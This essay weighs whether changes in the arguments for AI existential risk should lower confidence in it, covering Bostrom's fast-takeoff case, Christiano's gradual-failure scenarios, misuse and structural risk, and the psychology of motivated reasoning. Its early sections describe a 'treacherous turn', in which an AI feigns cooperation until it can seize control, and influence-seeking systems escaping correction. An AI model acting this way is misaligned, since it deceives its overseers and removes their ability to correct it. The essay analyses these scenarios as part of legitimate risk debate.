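# Whether the changing arguments for AI risk should lower confidence in it

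## How the arguments for worrying about AI changed

In this debate, AI risk means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do humanity severe and lasting harm. The most extreme form is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other outcome that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for taking that risk seriously in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), building on more than a decade of writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety. The case attracted strong interest in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money or a career can do the most good. Many of them also care about people who will live in the distant future, so they consider a catastrophe that would destroy that future worse than almost anything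 else. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by the movement's careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, such arguments moved millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and led many people to change careers.

Tom Adamczewski pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that people who gave AI this priority no longer all gave Bostrom's reasons for it. Adamczewski wrote the piece at the Governance of AI Programme, part of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. He identifies three features of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom locates the danger in alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. He assumes that superintelligent AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in capability, called a discontinuity or fast takeoff, rather than through gradual progress.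 And he concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely.

### What the sudden jump does in the classic argument

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made the classic argument for worrying about AI. Richard Ngo, then new to AI safety research, summarised it in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). In his summary, a superintelligent system will behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a score that ranks possible outcomes, because any other pattern of choice is provably irrational. Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values precisely. A system that strongly optimises for any other function will try to seize control, because control helps with nearly every goal, and the future it builds will contain very little of what people care about.

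The argument so far does not depend on speed. A sceptic can accept all of it and still reply that engineers will notice a badly behaved system and fix it, as they do with other technology. Bostrom uses the discontinuity to answer this objection at three points in his argument.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains how a fast takeoff can give one project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project is a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the lead is six months and the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it takes three weeks, the leader finishes before its closest rival has begun. If the transition takes ten years, the same lead is a twentieth of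 that time, and rivals have years to copy or buy what the leader knows. Even when the two projects' transitions overlap, if progress keeps accelerating, a project slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace's summary also lists factors other than speed, including the spread of ideas and the chance that governments regulate or confiscate the winnings.

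Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this step in a guest passage on the same page, so the disagreement over the discontinuity dates back to the book itself. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he called conceivable but unlikely.

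A sudden jump in capabilities also supports what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved openly. Once it is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating without warning. If this can happen, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about the system's goals. But the scenario is much harder to sustain if capabilities rise gradually, because many systems ought to try and fail to deceive people before any system succeeds. People would catch them and learn what sort of thing they were building, an opportunity they would miss if capabilities jumped suddenly.

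The sceptic's remaining remedy is trial and error, which works only if people can see a failure and survive it long enough to make repairs. The treacherous turn hides the failure until late, and a decisive strategic advantage makes the first serious failure the last, because the system can then prevent anyone from modifying it. Bostrom uses these steps to get from not knowing how to align such a system to concluding that catastrophe is likely. Without a sudden jump in capability, he would need some other reason to think that people could not correct their mistakes. Readers dispute how far *Superintelligence* relied on such a jump. Wei Dai, who took part in the early discussions, replied to Ngo that he and others also feared a world of many competing AIs, for reasons that had little to do with sudden growth.

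### Arguments that do without the jump

Its closest successor, usually called the prosaic alignment argument, keeps the worry about alignment and drops the discontinuity. Adamczewski associates it with Christiano and Grace. "Prosaic" describes AI built with ordinary machine learning, without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. The argument is that such systems could still end up with harmful goals and too much power, even if they improve gradually. In Ngo's version, AIs become the world's dominant economic actors at about the time they reach human level. They control the most important corporations and have so much political influence that people can no longer coordinate to limit them. A company or country that slows down to align its systems loses ground to one that does not. As the systems pass human ability, their decisions grow too complex for people to evaluate, and eventually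 nobody can correct the difference between their values and ours.

Christiano gave a fuller picture in *What failure looks like* (2019), which described two processes by which AI could go wrong. He said the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone was "probably not what failure will look like".

One of the failures Christiano describes comes from relying on what can be measured. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly and poorly for others. A machine can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measurable stand-ins for their goals ever more effectively while those stand-ins drift away from what people wanted. Police systems, for instance,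 would drive down complaints by hiding failures and creating a false sense of security. People would grow richer for a while, and informed observers would honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The other process begins with machine learning, which searches through many candidate policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful until some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, left humans unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. The influence-seeking systems would then have no further reason to cooperate.

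Trial and error also breaks down in Christiano's story, though more slowly. People correct problems for a time with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Later the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for unaided humans to repair, and they have to rely on systems with the same defect to repair it. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano adds that if people are good at dealing with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one frightening enough to provoke a real response. His argument relies on complexity and competition where Bostrom's relied on a sudden jump in capability, and it is less certain that these are enough. The argument has to explain why people would not fix misaligned systems early, while those systems are still weak, and Christiano gives a plausible account of how that could happen without showing that it would.

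He writes that faster progress makes both processes worse, and that with a fast enough takeoff his expectations move towards the stock image, with the same basic problems unfolding inside one laboratory. In a comment under the post, he explained that he had set the story in something close to business as usual so that readers could separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as a fast takeoff.

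Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in AI ability also changes which gap in ability matters. A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of the runner-up. In Christiano's scenario, no single system has to be far ahead of the others, and the risk depends on the gap between AI systems as a whole and humans.

The other arguments Adamczewski lists do not depend on an alignment failure. Misuse risk is harm from people who deliberately use AI for bad ends, and the AI might do exactly what they ask. Ngo's examples include destructive new weapons, which AI could help people invent faster than they learn to control them, and a totalitarian state that is almost impossible to overthrow because its surveillance and enforcement are automated.

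Adamczewski's remaining two arguments are that AI could make war between great powers more likely and that competition could wear away human values. Both are examples of what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, researchers connected with the same Oxford governance group, call structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they object to sorting every AI danger into misuse or accident. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person behaved badly or a machine malfunctioned. Structural risk arises earlier, when a technology changes everyone's incentives. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped bring on the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. On this view, their interlocking timetables forced governments, many of which entered the war for defensive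 reasons, into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

The same could happen with AI and nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to track, a state could begin to fear losing that ability, and even a purely defensive government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI systems at all. For cases like this, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have removed most of the danger. Where it would not, they compare the situation to an avalanche, and think it more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

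Value erosion follows the same pattern in economic life. When firms or states can gain an edge by giving up something people value, such as privacy, strong competition pushes all of them to give it up, and any that refuse fall behind, though everyone may regret the result. Bostrom discussed this idea in a 2004 essay, ten years before *Superintelligence*.

These categories overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed a weak vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so it could be counted under either heading.

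| Argument | What a proponent has to assume | Harm claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | AI's goals conflict with ours, and one system's abilities jump suddenly | Existential catastrophe, as a likely outcome |
| Prosaic alignment argument | AI's goals diverge from ours while AI gradually takes over economic and political decisions | Human values lose control of the future; its proponents do not settle whether that counts as existential |
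| Misuse risk | AI gives malicious or reckless people much greater power | Deadly weapons, political disruption, lasting tyranny; rarely existential |
| Structural risk: great-power war | AI unsettles deterrence or the balance of power | Major war; rarely existential |
| Structural risk: value erosion | Competition rewards those who sacrifice other values for performance | Gradual loss of things people value; rarely existential |

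The judgements of scale in the last column are Adamczewski's. Ngo was more worried about misuse, and thought people might well be malicious or irrational enough to use new weapons even when doing so would lead to human extinction. Adamczewski also said that proponents had generally made the newer arguments in less detail than the early ones. Bostrom set out his premises at book length, so critics such as Christiano could pick out the one they rejected. Most of the later arguments were spread across blog posts, so by 2019 it was harder to say exactly what someone who accepted them had to believe. Adamczewski therefore asked people who prioritised AI to say which arguments had persuaded them.

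Some of the "newer" arguments had been available all along. Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* appeared in August 2014, the same summer as Bostrom's book, and already contained the claim that human values would not be the only ones shaping the future. Adamczewski recorded a change in which arguments were prominent.

### Ngo's four changes

Ngo made a similar observation after attending a conference on beneficial AI in January 2019, where he was struck by how much the participants' reasons for caring about safety varied. He had thought of these reasons as parts of one idea, but now he counted at least six serious arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. He admitted that his way of dividing them was subjective. When Dai objected that talk of changed reasons was unfair to the field's early members, Ngo replied in the comments on *Disentangling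 arguments for the importance of AI safety* by listing four changes he thought had taken place over the previous decade.

Researchers had become much more concerned with what he calls the target loading problem. Even if people knew exactly what goal they wanted an AI to have, they would not know how to build a system that tries to achieve it. His example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced humans who want many other things. Researchers had also come to talk less about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself to become more intelligent, and more about what happens as developers add computing power. Along with this shift, he believed, a larger share of them expected a slow takeoff. They now saw the prosaic alignment problem as both more important and more tractable. Finally, critics had attacked the coherence arguments, according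 to which a rational agent must act like a maximiser and advanced AI will therefore pursue long-term goals without limit.

The move towards slow takeoff and prosaic alignment matches what Adamczewski saw. The other two changes concern an earlier step in the argument, why an AI would have dangerous goals in the first place, so the shift went beyond the loss of one premise about speed. Ngo presented his list as one person's impression, described himself as a newcomer with a very limited perspective on the field's history, and invited correction. Dai, who had been in the field much longer, agreed that the changes were real but disagreed about what they implied.

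Ngo regarded changing reasons for an unchanged conclusion as a warning sign of motivated reasoning, which means looking for reasons to support what one already wants to believe. Adamczewski credited many of the ideas in his piece to Ben Garfinkel, who wanted far more scrutiny of the classic argument but still favoured expanding work on AI safety. A more charitable reader could see the same history as a young field correcting its early mistakes. One can judge between these views without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. The question is how much confidence in a priority, if any, everyone else should lose when its supporters keep it but replace their reasons for it.

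## The view that a changed reason behind a fixed conclusion is a warning sign

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo wrote that, as a general rule, a statement with more arguments behind it is more likely to be true. This rule favours the AI safety field, but he gave it little weight because anyone can make up poor arguments and one strong argument outweighs any number of them. He had expected to find one argument for AI safety and found six, but he could conclude little from that until someone judged how good each one was.

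He also treated the spread of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, because he saw new reasons for an unchanged conclusion as a sign of motivated reasoning. He found this sign more worrying when people treat the belief as socially important. He thought vagueness made the problem worse, since it was unclear which assumptions and conclusions the arguments shared. A critic who refutes one argument then cannot tell how much of the rest to reject.

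Ngo originally wrote "your conclusions", but after Dai objected he changed the wording to describe a field, which limits what the warning can show. When one person drops a reason and still holds the belief just as firmly, something else must be supporting the belief. The reasons given in a field can change without anyone doing this, because newcomers arrive with their own.

Ngo also replied to his own warning with an argument he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Among people who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one, some might have feared deliberate use, and others an accident, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or the political instability that such weapons would bring. Their reasons would have been as mixed as those Ngo heard at the 2019 conference, and they would have been right to worry. But Ngo picked a danger that turned out to be real,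 so the comparison does not show how often imaginary dangers attract a similar mixture. The people in his example also hold their different reasons at the same time, whereas his warning is about reasons that replace one another.

### Arguments collected after the conclusion

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) had already explained why it matters whether the conclusion or the arguments came first. In its example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Some signs are imperfect evidence of which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes that hold diamonds. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. Each line may be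 true, but the arguer chose the conclusion by looking at the bids and would have written the opposite if the other owner had paid more. A reader who knows this can tell which owner paid more, but may learn nothing about where the diamond is.

A curious inquirer works in the opposite order. They list the signs on both boxes, weigh them, and only then write that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. Different signs would have led them to a different number, so the number is evidence about which box holds the diamond.

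Yudkowsky meant this mainly as advice about one's own thinking. His example is a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons why the car might not need repair. The driver is following a rule never to repair anything expensive, so their safety depends on how good that rule is, whatever reasons they find afterwards. If AI safety researchers had likewise settled on their priority before looking for support, the newer arguments would have no effect on whether it was the right one.

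Even then, the arguments would be some evidence, because making a convincing case for a false claim is often hard, as dkl9 (2023) replied to Yudkowsky in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. To see how much weaker the evidence becomes, suppose that an argument has a 10% chance of looking convincing if its conclusion is false and a 30% chance if it is true. If someone picks a single argument in advance and it looks convincing, that favours the conclusion by 3 to 1.

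Suppose each argument for a conclusion has a 30% chance of looking convincing if the conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If someone tries one argument and finds it convincing, a listener who started at even odds would move to 75%. Now suppose they try ten independent arguments and report only that they found a convincing one. At least one of the ten would look convincing 97% of the time if the conclusion is true and 65% of the time if it is false. The report therefore favours the conclusion by about 1.5 to 1, and the same listener would move to 60%.

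| Arguments tried | Chance of a convincing one if the conclusion is false | Chance if it is true | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 96% | Over 99.9% | 1.04 to 1 |

These figures treat the attempts as independent, but several arguments about AI share premises. The figures also depend on how easily the audience is convinced. If an argument had a 3% chance of convincing the audience when the conclusion was true and a 1% chance when it was false, a single convincing argument would favour the conclusion by 3 to 1. Finding at least one in ten tries would still favour it by about 2.7 to 1. A long search therefore weakens the evidence only slightly when bad arguments rarely convince the audience. This counts against the newer arguments for AI risk, because readers can more easily accept an argument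 without scrutiny when its proponents have made it only briefly.

The example also assumes that the searcher hides the failures. Failures that a listener can see count against the conclusion. With the original figures, one failed argument followed by one convincing argument favours the conclusion by 2.3 to 1, while five failures followed by one success count slightly against it. Critics attacked the classic argument in the open, so anyone can take its problems into account. It is much harder to know how many other arguments people tried privately and dropped.

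How people first reached the conclusion also matters. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that people always reach a bottom line by some procedure, which might be consulting a Ouija board or the car's manual, and considers how good that procedure was. The classic argument persuaded many people to prioritise AI. Unlike the auction bids, that argument has some bearing on the truth. If it was sound apart from its claim about speed, it gave the priority some initial support. If it was badly wrong, the newer arguments have to support the priority almost alone.

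Yudkowsky warned against using this idea to dismiss opponents. Anyone who dismisses every critic as a clever arguer can keep whatever beliefs they started with. A hired arguer can also be right. If one argues that it is daytime because the sun is shining, it probably is daytime.

### How people replace their reasons

Yudkowsky's arguer cheats knowingly, but Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that ordinary people do something similar without noticing. Someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion still tries to be rational and to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. But the wish affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind, so the person uses only part of what they know while believing they are objective.

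In one experiment that Kunda describes, participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who had just answered every sample question correctly. The experimenters randomly assigned them to expect him as either a partner or an opponent. Future partners rated his ability higher. Future opponents played down his score by rating the average student as better at the game and luck as more important. But even they rated him above average, so they did not deny the evidence altogether.

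According to Kunda, people give up a conclusion they like when they cannot construct a respectable case for it. This makes motivated reasoning hard to detect from outside. A motivated field would drop a refuted argument and look for a better one, and an honest field might do the same. They would differ in how their confidence changed in the meantime, which can't be seen from a list of their arguments.

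The effects of prior beliefs can also be mistaken for the effects of motives. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it did not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with. That could be bias, but someone with good grounds for a view may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts it. Kunda tried to separate the two explanations with an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

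People can also hold on to a belief they have no stake in. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave students a new belief and then took away the evidence for it. In their first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford students read files on two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of these students, the successful firefighter took more risks, and for the other half he took fewer. They wrote an explanation of the pattern, and the experimenters then told two-thirds of them that the evidence was fictitious.

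Those students then predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer new questions. Students who had read that risk-takers succeed expected successful firefighters to choose the risky answer 32 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Students who had read the opposite expected successful firefighters to choose it about 6 points less often. A control group that had seen no evidence expected them to choose it 19 points more often. The two groups' predictions still differed because of the fictitious files.

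A second experiment, with 60 students, tested the effect of writing an explanation. Among students who never learned that the files were fictitious, the two groups' predictions differed by 81 points. The difference was 68 points among those who learned the truth after writing an explanation, and 36 among those who learned it without having written one. Anderson and colleagues concluded that an explanation a person has worked out keeps making the belief seem likely after the evidence is discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, had already found that students kept their impressions of their own ability after learning that the experimenters had fixed their test scores in advance. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) summarises later research which found that writing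 an explanation for the opposite claim weakens the effect.

People who have spent years working out how an AI might seize control may find the outcome likely for that reason alone, even after they stop believing in the sudden jump that first made it seem likely. This explanation doesn't accuse them of motivated reasoning, and they could test it by writing equally detailed accounts of how AI development goes well. But critics disputed some of the classic argument's premises without showing that it was fictitious. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledged that even discredited evidence can draw someone's attention to a real mechanism, in which case some lasting change of belief is reasonable. Someone who read Bostrom for the fast takeoff may have learned from him that machines could pursue goals nobody intended, which doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

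The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, come closest to describing the behaviour that worried Ngo. They say that a person rationalises when something that is not good evidence, such as self-interest, leads them to favour a conclusion and then biases their search for reasons. When a critic undermines one of those reasons, the person is likely to look for another. Their example is Jonathan Haidt's study of reactions to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and never tell anyone. Most participants call it wrong. Some mention birth defects first, then harm to the relationship, and when the story rules out both reasons, they say they just know it is wrong. Other researchers dispute Haidt's interpretation.

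Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest diagnosing rationalisation by asking whether a person would have kept roughly the same confidence if their reasons had not been available, though they say this test is neither necessary nor sufficient. AI safety stayed a priority after the idea of a sudden takeoff lost support, which could suggest rationalisation, but a person who had several good reasons from the start would also stay confident after losing one. The test also has to be applied to individuals. Christiano's concern did not rest on a sudden takeoff even in 2014, so the field's loss of confidence in one did not weaken his case. The test is more troubling for someone who relied on a sudden takeoff, gave up the idea, and was just as worried afterwards.

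Someone who kept a conclusion while their reasons for it changed might still have sound reasons now. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe "basis shifting", in which someone starts with a biased opinion, investigates, and happens to find good grounds for it. They add that people who discover bias in their own past will be tempted to claim that this happened to them.

Expertise does not seem to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers versions of familiar puzzles, including the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The order and wording of the cases substantially affected their judgements. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, philosophers were also at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that made their judgements look consistent after the fact. People who reason well may be better at spotting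 weak arguments, but they are also better at finding arguments for what they already think. Schwitzgebel and Ellis put more hope in exposure to opposing views and in concrete predictions that could turn out false.

Some related psychology has fared badly. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency, and Kunda based part of her case on experiments testing it. In a standard design, participants argue against their own view, and the theory predicts that they will change their minds mainly when they feel they chose to make the argument. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that when many laboratories repeated the experiment, attitudes changed whether or not participants had a choice. The theory's best-known story has also lost its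 support. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) described a flying-saucer group that became more committed and began recruiting after its predicted flood did not arrive. Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) found that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. So the group does not support comparisons between AI safety researchers and doomsday believers who become more committed when a prediction fails.

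The trivia, caffeine and firefighter experiments do not depend on that story or on the failed design. But *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, lists three basic questions that remain open, including how to tell whether motivated reasoning produced a given judgement. Outsiders cannot tell this from a field's publications if psychologists cannot reliably do so in a laboratory.

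### Motives for believing in AI risk

Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is more likely when a belief is central to a person's identity. Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) compared rationalisation to a crime, which needs both a motive and an opportunity. Arguments about future AI provide plenty of opportunity because they depend on many judgements of plausibility, and mistakes are rarely corrected quickly. There is some evidence of motive in what members of the community have written about themselves.

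On the effective altruism movement's online forum, a mathematician and computer scientist described three habits of thought that had once made them too confident in AI risk. One was wanting their work to have cosmic importance. Their skills already brought them money, enjoyment and respect, and AI safety offered the one thing missing, a chance to decide whether the universe had a future worth having. They called this fertile ground for motivated reasoning. They also thought they had been misled by words such as "self-driving", which made software sound as if it had intentions, and by stating probabilities as ordinary percentages, which makes very small numbers feel absurd.

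This is useful testimony about how one person came to a belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. Readers asked for the missing arguments about AI itself. The author put the probability that AI safety work would be effective below one in 10^50, based on what they called a very rough draft. Their test of rewriting every claim without the language of agency works for the classifiers and video recommendations they used as examples, but much less well for a system that plans and carries out long tasks.

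Another complaint on the forum was about social pressure. The co-founder of an AI start-up, who still identified as an effective altruist, wrote that slowing AI development had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other principles did. As evidence, they cited a prominent campaigner who had publicly called them a traitor for starting the company. Several people replied that the attack was unreasonable and that the campaigner did not speak for the movement. Others said people were angry because the founder had worked for a research group funded by donors concerned about AI safety, and had then set up a company to speed AI up. The founder answered that the company had separate funding and would make no meaningful use of the earlier work. Another reader said it was lazy to compare the community to a cult, since anyone who disagrees with a group can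 make that comparison.

The exchange is some evidence that dissenters face social penalties, which Ngo thought made changing reasons more suspicious. It is weaker evidence about the shift in arguments itself. A person can put AI risk first and still oppose slowing AI down, and someone who builds AI for a living has their own motives for finding the community's worries exaggerated. People in the community also have a motive to doubt the risk, since few people enjoy believing that humanity may lose control of its future. Tallying these motives is unlikely to settle how much anyone's confidence should fall.

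### Worries that nobody can settle

A field can end up with a weak case for a fixed priority even if none of its members is biased. Garfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. Suppose that a new danger seems at first to have about a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by default. Nine times out of ten, examining it clearly would make people less worried. So they stop worrying about most of the dangers they can examine, and stay moderately worried about those they cannot.

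With ten such dangers, five easy to analyse and five hard, there is a 59% chance that researchers will find all five easy ones harmless. The remaining worries would then all be dangers that nobody understands. Each would be exactly as likely as it was at the start, though an outsider might suspect that the researchers preferred vague threats.

Garfinkel thinks AI fits this pattern. Climate researchers have models with some proven validity and records of past temperature changes. When he wrote, people studying misaligned AI relied on loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous terms, and the behaviour of systems that played video games and would probably differ greatly from later ones. Even if the true risk were fairly small, he wrote, it would be hard to become confident of that. He also noticed discussion moving away from a quick extinction towards the vaguer idea of humanity losing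 control of its future. He found that idea hard to define because no generation has ever really chosen its future. Nobody decided, for example, that farming should replace hunting and gathering. This vaguer worry is harder to refute than a definite claim about speed.

He did not conclude that the community was wrong to worry. A person might expect that clearer thinking would probably make AI seem less dangerous, and still make it their top priority because they cannot yet rule out that it would make AI seem much more dangerous. This selection effect means the worry's survival should not count as evidence for it, but it gives no reason to lower the original 10%. Much then depends on the starting estimate. Garfinkel observed that some people seem to start near 50% and ask for evidence to lower their estimate, while he starts low and expects others to give him reasons to raise his.

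Unlike an explanation based on simple bias, his account also predicts that as AI systems become easier to study, concern about them will fall in about nine cases out of ten. If people still find a danger worrying after examining it much more closely, its vagueness can no longer explain their worry.

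## One priority supported by several different arguments

Some people make AI their top priority because of accidents such as misalignment, others because of misuse or structural risk. Even if they all reason honestly, it is odd that they choose the same cause, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another. Gregory Lewis, a doctor in the effective altruism movement, named this pattern in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016).

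In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare. Oliver then says that donating to the opera is best for human welfare too. The opera probably does people some good, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing else did more. Eleanor may reasonably suspect that Oliver loves opera and looked for reasons to support it.

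### Why one option rarely wins twice

Lewis plots each option as a dot on a graph, with its score on one standard along the bottom and its score on another up the side. If the standards are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and the winner on one standard is no likelier than any other option to win on the second. Lewis calls this no convergence. If the standards match perfectly, the dots form a straight line and the same option wins on both, which Lewis calls strong convergence. Most real pairs of standards show weak convergence. People who run fast also tend to throw far, for example, but the best sprinter is seldom the best discus thrower. The dots then form an ellipse with a rounded end, so the dot furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

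Trade-offs partly explain this, since elite athletes train for one event at the expense of others. But the winners would usually differ even without trade-offs, as Lewis showed in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these are unrelated. In a population where ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three standard deviations above. Only about one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so probably none of the ten is, but around eleven of the 500 should be. Those eleven score at least five when the two traits are added, while a typical member of the group of ten scores four. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though extra intelligence always helps.

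Even when two standards are modestly correlated, the same option is unlikely to be best on both. If the correlation is 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and scores follow a bell curve, the same one of ten options wins on both about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if the standards are unrelated. The correlation has to reach about 0.78 for the same option to have an even chance of winning on both, or about 0.91 if there are a hundred options.

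Lewis wrote that it is less surprising for one option to be best by two standards when there are few options, when the standards are closely related, or when a few options score enormously higher than the rest. He did not apply any of this to AI. He criticized, among others, people who come to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly and then find that the poverty charity they already supported is the best way to improve it. He admitted that he could find no good examples among far-future causes. He thought the reason was either his own bias or that these causes were too obscure to have attracted many careless supporters.

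### Ten causes and three standards

Suppose donors rank ten causes on accidents, misuse and structural harm, and a cause's rank on one list is unrelated to its rank on the others. The cause that ranks first on accidents has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first on misuse, the same chance on structural harm, and a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first on both. Someone who finds AI at the top of all three lists should wonder whether they ranked the causes fairly.

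One reply is that the standards are related. A more powerful technology is harder to correct when it goes wrong, more useful to a terrorist or dictator, and more disruptive to the balance of power. If AI is the most powerful technology on the list, its power alone could rank it first by all three standards.

A simple model shows how much of the agreement this could explain. Suppose each standard has some chance of ranking the causes by power alone, which puts the most powerful technology first, and otherwise puts a random one of the ten causes first. If that chance is 50%, the most powerful technology comes first on any one standard 55% of the time, and on all three about 17% of the time. The last column below shows how strongly finding AI first on all three favours bias over fair ranking, assuming a biased person would always find this.

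| Chance that each standard follows power alone | Chance that one cause wins on all three | Evidence for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 25% | 4% | 26 to 1 |
| 50% | 17% | 6 to 1 |
| 80% | 55% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |

The reply can remove nearly all of the suspicion only if a technology's power almost entirely determines its rank as a cause, which it probably doesn't. Power affects how much harm a technology could do, but a cause's rank also depends on how much extra work would help and how many people are already doing it. For misuse, AI has to compete with engineered pandemics, and for war between great powers, it has to compete with nuclear weapons. The example Zwetsloot and Dafoe give, of AI undermining deterrence, is itself about nuclear weapons. Someone who began with a fear of war and no interest in AI might well have put nuclear policy first.

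AI could also top several lists without any bias if it were far more dangerous than other risks. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century and nuclear weapons 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold difference, though he has since adjusted these figures slightly. But Ord already gives AI priority, so his estimates can't do much to allay the suspicion that such judgements are biased.

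The reply also has a drawback. If power drives all three rankings, anyone who overestimates AI's power will overrate AI on all three. The three arguments together would then provide little more support than one alone.

A cause can come first overall without coming first on any standard, just as an athlete can win a decathlon without winning any event. Accidents, misuse and structural harm are all harms that can be added up, so a person can put AI first because of the total without claiming any coincidence. But if they give up one of the arguments, the total shrinks and they should lower AI's score. Someone who drops the argument about accidents, turns to misuse and gives AI the same score as before is treating each argument as sufficient on its own, and Lewis's warning applies to them.

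### How to count the causes

Whether AI remains the top priority also depends on what counts as one cause. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, urged the movement to look well beyond traditional AI safety, to subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, their character and their ability to persuade people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.)

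He later surveyed 16 people at a February 2026 summit on existential security, and warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He asked them to rank nine areas where they might assign a highly capable person. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI. The risk of biological catastrophe came fifth.

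AI won easily if it counts as a single cause, but if each area counts separately, misaligned AI, the subject of the classic argument, had already lost first place. The broad label also makes it easy for AI to win, because six of the nine areas concerned AI. If people ranked the areas at random, an AI area would come first two-thirds of the time. It would come first on each of three unrelated standards about 30% of the time, far more often than 1 in 100.

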